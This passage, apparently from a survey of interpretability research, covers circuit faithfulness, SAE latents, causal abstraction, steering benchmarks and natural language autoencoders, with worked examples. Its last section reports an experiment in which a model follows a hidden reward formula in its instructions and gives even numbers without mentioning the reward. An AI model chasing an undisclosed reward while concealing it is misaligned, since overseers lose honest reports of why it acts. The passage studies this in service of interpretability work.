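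This tests sufficiency. To test necessity, the researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. If the rest still gives 3.0, its score is 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, and the circuit is mostly unnecessary.

The score can also hide large errors because it is usually calculated from averages. A circuit that gives 5.4 on half of the applications and 1.2 on the other half also averages 3.3, even though it doesn't match the whole model on any of them. And a circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that normally weaken the behaviour.

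### Consistency and specificity

Ablating a circuit may damage a task only because the circuit contains parts that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore also tested whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter across examples of a task, and specific if ablating it harms that task more than others.

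The experiments used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, two sets of science questions, and indirect object identification. In the last task, a model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the milk to", where the right answer is "Anna".

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every part's effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of its prompts. They then set these parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They compared the result with ablating an equally large random set of the same kinds of parts:

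necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If a model's accuracy is 90% originally, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is 45/90, or 0.5.

The table shows results for two ways of estimating effects, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses without another task's circuit.

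| Parts | Median consistency, EAP-IG | Median consistency, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were whole MLP blocks. Circuits of neurons are specific to a task but change from prompt to prompt. In a smaller test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

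The 10% rule may partly explain why neurons had low consistency. In the smallest of these models, it selects about 23,000 neurons per prompt, many of which may hardly matter. But neurons were still much less consistent than larger parts when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%.

Consistency also does not guarantee that a circuit matters. For Boolean logic, the same heads and MLP blocks appeared repeatedly, yet ablating them did little more harm than ablating random ones. The circuits found also depended heavily on the method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23 (the shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Researchers who describe "the circuit" for a task therefore need to name the method and the kind of parts.

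### How many latents affect the output

If most latents barely affect the output, a well-labelled latent chosen only for its activations may be irrelevant to what the model does. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, counted the influential latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs of seven sizes. They estimated each latent's effect on 200 passages of general text by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output change, then averaging the absolute values. They also measured the effect of 1,000 latents directly by patching, and the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.84.

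A latent counted as causal if its estimated effect was above a threshold, which was chosen so that 2% of latents in the smallest SAE would pass. The first count in the bottom row therefore follows from that choice, and the finding is how the counts grow from there when the threshold stays the same.

| | SAE with 16,384 latents | SAE with 1,048,576 latents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that are ever active (more than 1 token in 10,000) | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6 times |
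| Latents with an effect above the threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35 times |

By this measure, the causal share of active latents falls from about 2% to 0.6%, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. The number of causal latents grew by a factor of 3.1 at three times the original threshold and 4.4 at ten times, but by a factor of 21.4 at a tenth of it, more than the number of active latents did. Sarkar and Deka had specified in advance that growth should stay below a factor of 10 for at least four of five thresholds. It did so for only three, and they report the test as failed. An appendix gives growth factors of 4.0 to 4.7 for thresholds from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the factor of 12.3 that the main text gives at 0.3 times the original.

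The SAEs in this comparison also had about the same number of active latents per token. In Gemma Scope's standard SAEs, where that number varies with size, the count of causal latents rose to 28,801. A larger SAE may also split one feature among several latents. If a latent with an effect of 4 becomes four latents with an effect of 1 each, a threshold of 2 excludes all four, although the model uses the feature as much as before. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that, with sparsity held constant, adding latents adds few that individually have a strong effect.

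Sarkar and Deka also compared how often latents are active with how likely they are to be causal, using 20 SAEs of four designs. In three of the designs, rarely active latents were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In TopK SAEs the correlation was +0.74, which they attribute to the TopK rule because it ties how often a latent is active to how strongly it activates. Frequency is a poor guide to importance, so discarding rare latents could remove important ones.

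Which latents count as causal also depends on the text. An earlier study found 56 latents that a small model, Pythia-70m, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. When Sarkar and Deka ranked latents by their effect on sentences that test agreement, the top 5% included 55 of the 56. On general text, only about 4% of the 56 were among the causal latents. The "minor" latent could likewise appear to have no effect on web pages and still determine the model's decisions on loan applications.

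A large effect on the output does not show that a latent is meaningful. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the SAE's trained encoder with a random one, the number of causal latents rose from 328 to 3,040. With the random encoder, almost every latent was active, and each still changed the output through its trained decoder direction.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether the output follows a stated rule, as faithful use requires. The researcher writes the rule as a small program, called the high-level model, whose intermediate steps are named variables. An alignment pairs each variable with a place in the network, such as a direction at one layer. The researcher makes matching changes to the program and the network and checks whether they give the same answer.

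The change is usually an interchange intervention, which replaces a variable's value on one input, the base, with its value on another, the source. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-digit addition. The program adds the ones digits, sets a variable called "carry" to 1 if their sum is above 9, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. The base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11.

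1. Run the program on both inputs. For the base, 7 + 4 = 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For the source, 8 + 1 = 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29.
2. Run the program on the base again with the source's carry. The tens digit is now 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the ones digit is still 1, so the answer is 81.
3. Run the network on the source and save the part of its activations that is aligned with the carry.
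4. Run the network on the base, insert the saved part, and let the later layers finish. The network passes if it answers 81.

Swapping the roles of the two inputs gives another prediction. The program answers 39 to 18 + 11 when it uses the carry from 27 + 64.

Interchange accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's answer matches the program's. It can be misleadingly high if many pairs have the same carry, since swapping the carry then shouldn't change the answer. If half of the pairs are like this, an edit with no effect scores 50%. It is therefore best to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the answer should change.

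Interchange interventions are a stricter test than erasing a feature by amnesic probing, because the network has to give the particular wrong answer that was predicted. According to *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a program that predicts the network's answers with 100% accuracy is a faithful explanation of the network under the interventions performed.

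### Distributed alignment search

The network may not keep the carry in any single neuron or SAE latent. Distributed alignment search, a method that several of Wu's co-authors had developed, looks for the right direction by training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes each intervention as a rotation of both activations, a swap of the aligned part, and a rotation back. For a single direction v of length 1, this comes to:

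h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

Let the base activation be (3, 1), the source activation (1, 5), and v = (0.6, 0.8). The projections on v are 2.6 for the base and 4.6 for the source. The edit adds 2v to the base, which gives (4.2, 2.6). This result matches the source along v and the base perpendicular to v.

The search starts from a random direction v. It runs many interchange interventions, compares the network's answers with the program's, and adjusts v by gradient descent to make them agree. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on held-out pairs.

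Wu and colleagues used the method to find where GPT-2 Small represents which of the two names comes first in the indirect object task. One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from zero) reached an interchange accuracy of 70%. The layer's full attention output reached about 48%, but none of its individual heads scored above 0%. The variable is spread over many heads, so a search restricted to single heads would have missed it.

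### Backup pathways

Removing a latent that a model uses can barely change its answer, because other parts of the model may compensate. Suppose the loan model's score for refusal is normally 4.0, and the "minor" latent contributes 3 of that. A later part is normally inactive, but adds 2.5 when the latent is missing. Ablating the latent then lowers the score only to 3.5, so its effect looks small. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites experiments by McGrath and colleagues that found such backup behaviour in large language models.

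The researcher can deal with this by ablating the latent and the suspected backup together, or by holding later parts at their original values while she ablates the latent. In the example, the second method lowers the score to 1.0, revealing the latent's full effect. Ablating the latent alone shows that the model can still refuse minors without it, while ablating it with later parts held fixed shows that it produced most of the refusal in the original run. The researcher needs to know about the backup if she wants to stop the model from using age, and about the latent if she wants to explain a past decision.

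### Activations that never occur

An intervention can also create a state that no real input produces. Suppose the latents for "minor" and "guardian's signature" are always active together in the bank's files. Switching off only one gives the later layers a combination they have never received, so their response may reveal little about how they handle real applications. Setting latents to zero carries the same risk if they are rarely zero.

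Mean ablation and patching from a closely matched text both reduce this risk. Researchers can also compare edited activations with ordinary ones. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages in place of zeros and reached the same conclusions.

Unusual activations are sometimes harmless. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) classes a change as harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, and pernicious if it switches on a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. Some questions also can't be answered without unusual states, since separating two features that always occur together requires creating a state in which they don't.

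### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed how a search for directions can find a pathway that the model never uses. They illustrate it with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with values h = (x, 0, x), and its output is:

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

In normal runs only the third unit affects the output, because the output ignores the first unit and the second is always zero. Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received the source input.

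The edit works because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the second can change the output. Patching along their combined direction converts the difference in the first unit into a change in the second. Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in MLP layers, where many directions have no effect on later layers. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on what it writes.

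They looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, using distributed alignment search to find one direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that the next weights map to zero, and patched along the rest. The shift in the table is the percentage by which patching reduces the model's log-odds preference for the right name. At 0% the preference is unchanged, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

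| Edit | Shift | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, but the MLP direction loses most of it. If the MLP layer carried the variable in normal runs, patching the whole layer (first row) should also have shifted the answer towards the other name.

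Wu and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. A model's activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, and a genuine representation can overlap with those directions. They argue that the test can therefore reject good explanations, using the copying network as an example. The part of the third unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, although everyone agrees that the third unit carries the number.

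That calculation depends on leaving the vector short. Makelov and colleagues instead patch along the whole line it spans, which is equivalent to scaling it back to length 1. The output is then 5 for both the third unit and the supposedly illusory direction, because the network has only one output and the same line remains in both cases. Neither version of the test identifies the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles.

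The evidence from GPT-2 is also disputed. Wu and colleagues regard an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and point out that the shift can be large without changing any answer. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several parts of GPT-2 carry the same signal, so a part that reliably moves the log odds halfway deserves attention even if it can't change the answer alone.

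In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably doesn't work for other facts, and shows only that the model can return the source's answer.

Both groups' interchange accuracy measurements on GPT-2 show a good direction in the residual stream and almost nothing in the MLP. A researcher can avoid much of the problem by training on many examples, testing on new ones, and checking that patching the whole layer has an effect.

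### Parasite features

The subspace illusion involves a pathway that is inactive during normal runs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that a search can also combine two directions that the model uses for unrelated purposes, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

Researchers made up a rule that no English speaker follows, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In Pythia-1B, they found an alignment under which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. The model distinguishes gender and has a direction that controls verb number, but nobody would expect it to make verb number depend on gender.

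The carry in addition is a more troubling case, because the rule is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit sums. Alignments that only rotate the activations failed to find the carry. Slightly more flexible alignments, which also allow any invertible linear map of two of the rotated coordinates, changed answers as the program predicts, such as from 91 to 81. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed those two dimensions from the activations, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs this "carry" to add. Removing two random dimensions gave an average accuracy of 99.12%.

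They also plotted the model's answer at each point in the two dimensions. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the other. For grammatical number agreement, which the model does use, each input already lay in the region that produces its own answer. The same kind of alignment could also make the carry shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible addition program would do.

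The ablation is strong but not conclusive evidence because, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, a backup might have replaced the missing dimensions. Their definition also requires the two directions to be causally independent, a condition they describe only informally. Researchers most need the definition for plausible rules, but those are the hardest to apply it to. It is easiest to apply when the rule is absurd, as with gender and verb number.

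### Alignments that fit any program

With even more flexible alignments, the test stops distinguishing between programs at all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any program can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the same task, if the alignment can be an arbitrary reversible function. The proof makes four more assumptions:

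- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every output can be reached from some activation at every layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the program's steps.

The second assumption makes the flexible alignment powerful. If an activation identifies its input, the alignment can in effect compute what the program would output and insert an activation that produces it. Like an overly powerful probe, the alignment then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

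Sutter, Minder and colleagues found the same effect in language models. The program for the indirect object task had one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible alignment, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear alignments were nearly perfect only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

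The obvious response is to allow only linear alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, as it reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks do have such representations, however, so a linear search could miss a variable that a network uses. Linear alignments may therefore be too weak, but unrestricted ones can fit anything. Parasite features show that even linear alignments can fit too much.

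Testing an alignment on new inputs helps, because the theorem guarantees that an alignment exists for a given set of inputs, but not that one trained on some inputs will work on others. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible alignment's accuracy was low. An untrained network can also serve as a control, like random tags for probes. If an alignment works equally well on random weights, its success is not evidence about what the model learned.

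### Several explanations for one network

Even if one explanation of a network passes a causal test, others with different intermediate steps may pass it too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, which showed that many different programs can align with one network.

For example, suppose the loan model asks for a manual check when exactly one of two documents is missing. One program computes whether at least one is missing and whether both are missing, then combines the answers. Another computes whether only the first is missing and whether only the second is missing, then combines those. Both give the right result for every application, but their intermediate variables differ. If the network's activations encode all four facts, and later layers respond to changes in them as each program predicts, both programs may pass the test.

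Sometimes a researcher can tell which program the network follows by performing another intervention, one for which the two programs predict different answers. If no possible intervention can distinguish the programs, they may be two descriptions of the same computation, and there may be no fact about which one the network "really" follows. Wu and colleagues take a similar view of the copying network, which they say implements the same copying in more than one way.

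*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats misleading findings as a statistical problem. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports that similar artefacts are common in interpretability, even in causal analyses.

### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these mistakes come from making a stronger claim than the evidence allows. It uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, whose three levels are observation, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not justify claims at a higher one.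 The paper's main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: editing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Edits here change refusals under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of attack |
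| Counterfactual: for one harmful answer, a particular edit would have led to a refusal | The edit would have caused a refusal in that run | The edit would work on other prompts |

An SAE's low reconstruction error and a latent's accurate label are observations, whereas patching is an intervention. If patching changes the average output, it shows that the edited part is sufficient to shift the behaviour, but not that the part is necessary or that no other part could do the same. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both necessity and sufficiency, and treating uniqueness as a further claim.

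Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims went beyond the evidence. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the methods allowed. This is a pilot study, and the count depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal. Joshi and colleagues accept this and attribute the gap mainly to the field's unsettled terminology.

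*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* says that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable in current work. This is debatable, because a language model is easier to study than a patient in a medical trial. A researcher can rerun the model on exactly the same prompt, change one latent, and see what happens. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed, such as backup pathways, and to tell whether the edit changed only the property in question. The paper's conference abstract also counts predictions about unseen examples as counterfactuals, and rerunning an old prompt cannot verify those.

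Neel Nanda and others propose judging interpretability methods by whether they work on well-chosen practical tasks, without requiring a correct account of the model's internals. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over to another only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the second task.

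## Features that describe an input and features that change an output

A label based on the texts that activate a latent describes what the latent responds to, which can be quite different from its effect on the output. Some latents respond strongly to a word but have almost no effect on what the model writes. Others make the model write about a subject that is hard to guess from the texts that activate them.

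### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most.

The input score is based on 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent. It is the share of these sentences in which the token that activates the latent most also appears in the list.

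For the output score, they ran the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with and without amplifying the latent. In each run they found the token from the list that the model ranked highest, and calculated:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P(amplified) − P(original)

If amplifying a latent raises the probability of "hair" from near zero to 0.8 and moves it to the top of the ranking, the output score is about 0.8.

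One latent at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was most active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

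Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both. The main text shows this in a scatter plot, where most latents lie close to one of the axes, but gives no percentage. The few exceptions often promoted words that commonly follow the word they detect; for example, one that detected "contact" made the model write "lenses".

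These scores only cover latents whose role is tied to particular words. Suppose the loan model's "minor" latent responds to "17" and "school" and makes "refuse" more likely at the end of an application. Its input score would be zero, because "17" and "school" are not among the words it promotes. Its output score could be zero too, because "In my experience," contains no application to refuse. The latent could still track the criterion perfectly and determine every decision. Low input and output scores, as in the middle layers, are therefore not evidence that a latent is useless.

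### AxBench: detecting a concept and steering with it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with simpler methods, both for detecting concepts in a model's input and for steering its output. They studied two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and for each layer took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept and others that used related words in different senses.

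The detection test measures each method's AUC. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
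|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a model to detect or include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, by label | Uses the latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
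| SAE, by detection | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in 144 labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction that best separates the texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Between the two SAE rows, choosing latents by how well they detected the concept raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either SAE method.

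The best direction for reading a concept may differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Suppose an activation is h = (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is something unrelated. The direction (1, −1) reads s exactly, because n cancels. But steering by adding (1, −1) to the activation raises s by 2 and also lowers n by 1.

A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914, about the same as the best-detecting latents, so a high AUC here doesn't show that a latent tracks more than vocabulary. The SAEs' poor result may also be partly due to wrong labels, since a mislabeled latent is tested on a concept it never represented. Wu and colleagues point out that automated labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract patterns.

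### Replies to AxBench

Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped latents with low output scores.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE score reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, no latents dropped | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the gain as two- to threefold, which brings SAEs close to LoRA. But much of the gain did not come from selecting latents. At layer 31, three quarters of it appeared in the rerun before they dropped any. They suggest that the rerun may have used different instructions, or that the judge model is unstable. Dropping a latent also drops its concept from the average, while the published scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. The comparison therefore shows that the output score identifies latents that steer well, but not that SAEs can steer towards any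 chosen concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and matched each latent to the tag that best fitted its activations. On several of the sites, steering with these latents scored close to LoRA, though still below prompting. Leaving out the output score made little difference, although they had expected it to be essential.

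This complicates the division into input and output latents. If latents chosen only for what they detect also steer well, detection and steering must go together more often than Arad and colleagues' scores suggest, at least for some latents. Jørgensen and Hansen worked with common topics such as baseball, and kept only the 50 best matches on each site. Steering towards a topic is only expected to produce more text about it, so a latent that detects the topic well has a fair chance of doing that. The result may not hold for rare or abstract properties. Prompting also scored higher with Jørgensen and Hansen's labels than with the old ones, so the concepts were probably easier to steer towards by any method.

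They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, and they describe AxBench as having used one strength for all latents. But AxBench reports choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the choice of strength is unlikely to explain the difference.

It may also be a mistake to look for a single best latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour does not give the best steering. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, as we would expect if the SAE had split one feature among several latents.

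### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

The comparisons so far used existing SAEs. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 of their own to test whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. These covered three models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 3B), five SAE designs, and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active latents per token.

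An SAE's interpretability score was the accuracy of predictions made from descriptions of its latents, as in the tests of partly random SAEs. Its steering score was the AxBench score for 100 of its latents. Wang and colleagues ranked the SAEs by each score and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of SAEs is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed.

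The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared in those with 520 or more active latents.

They then selected latents by their effect on the output, using a measure called Δ token confidence. With the setting they preferred, it depends only on the probability of the most likely next token:

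Δ = −log p(amplified) + log p(original)

If amplifying a latent raises the top probability from 0.25 to 0.5, Δ is −0.69. Latents with large changes in either direction were kept. Unlike the output score, Δ does not reflect which word becomes more likely.

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
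| Selected by Δ token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but this is the average gap between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Measured directly against the output score, the gains are 41%, 37% and 13%. The researchers also tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best, which may inflate the scores somewhat. Both ways of selecting by output effect still did far better than no selection.

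After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the latents that steer best. Their evidence does not support a claim this strong, because the interpretability score describes the whole SAE rather than the selected latents. Those latents might be more or less interpretable than the rest, and the correlation would not show it. The result does show that an SAE's average interpretability poorly predicts how well its best latents steer.

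All of these steering scores measure whether the output comes to include the concept named in the latent's label. This suits someone who wants text about hair or baseball, but it is the wrong test for a latent whose function is to affect a decision. If amplifying the "minor" latent made the loan model refuse applications without ever mentioning minors, the latent would score near zero on AxBench.

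### Does steering show that a model uses a latent?

Researchers often argue that if steering with a latent changes a model's behaviour in line with the latent's label, the model uses the latent as the label describes. The best-known example is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One of 34 million latents was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When they fixed this latent at ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

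Anthropic then briefly offered the public a version of the model with this latent amplified. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison reports that he asked it to name a pet pelican and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

Templeton and colleagues call such results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the latents. They had labelled the latent using only texts that activate it, then tested it on prompts where it was inactive. A direction unconnected to the bridge would be unlikely to produce text about the bridge, so the result shows that later layers can turn this direction into such text. It would be odd for those layers to have learned this if the latent's normal activations had no effect.

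But the experiment doesn't measure what those normal activations do. When a user mentions the bridge, the latent is active, yet the model does not claim to be a bridge. Any effect the latent has in an ordinary run must be something else, such as helping the model recall the bridge's colour or city. Amplifying the latent could make the model claim to be a bridge through mechanisms that play no part in ordinary runs.

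Suppose a latent's strength z reaches at most 1 on ordinary text, and a later part of the model outputs max(0, z − 3). On ordinary text the output is always 0, so the model never uses this part to respond to the latent. Steering z to 10, ten times its maximum, raises the output to 7 and so has a large effect through this part.

Overlap between directions causes a similar problem. If the latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 to some other feature, a strength of 1 adds only 0.1 along that feature, which may be too little to matter, but a strength of 10 adds 1, as if the other feature were present. Part of the change in behaviour may then be due to a feature that nobody has looked at.

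Two other latents in the same study have better support. One was active on many kinds of programming errors. When Templeton and colleagues suppressed it on code that contained an error, the model predicted the output that correct code would have given. The latent was already active for the right reason before they intervened. However, they set it to minus five times its maximum, which it cannot reach by itself because its activations are never negative.

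Another latent was active on functions that add numbers. In unmodified runs where the model worked out what a piece of code would print, this latent was also among the ten largest estimated contributors to the answer when the code used addition. Amplifying it on code that multiplied 1 by 2 made the model answer 3 and explain that the function returns a sum. The estimate links the latent to ordinary addition, and the amplification shows how it can change the output.

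To get from steering to use, then, a researcher needs evidence from runs in which the latent has its normal values:

- Removing the latent from texts that activate it should change the output in the expected way, as in the necessity tests of the previous section.
- The effect should appear at strengths that ordinary text produces. A researcher can check this by raising the strength in steps from zero to the normal maximum.
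- Other latents and random directions, scaled to the same length, should not have the same effect.
- The change should be more specific than a change of topic. If the model uses the Golden Gate latent to recall facts, replacing it with a latent for the Brooklyn Bridge, at normal strength, should change the answer to "Which city is it in?" from San Francisco to New York.

If steering a latent does not change the output, the model may still use that latent. The latent may have an effect only in combination with another latent, or the prompt may not involve a decision that it could affect.

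### Descriptions in whole sentences

Natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation in sentences, instead of as a combination of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the squared error small:

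L = E‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Before this, both parts practise on summaries that another model wrote, which keeps the descriptions readable. The finished systems explain 60–80% of the variance.

As with an SAE, the loss rewards a description for preserving information in the activation, whether or not the model uses that information. It also doesn't require each sentence of the description to be true. The verbalizer often makes false claims about the text, such as naming a Korean historical source that the text never mentions, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

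#### Editing a description

To test whether descriptions have a causal connection to the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They then:

1. changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese",
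2. had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations,
3. subtracted the original from the edited version, and
4. steered the model with the difference.

The steering worked about half of the time, producing second lines that ended in "mouse" or "house". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on an older model at a layer known to be involved in planning rhymes.

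The edit contains the word "mouse", so the steering may have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at one token of the formula and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the effect must have depended on some later step.

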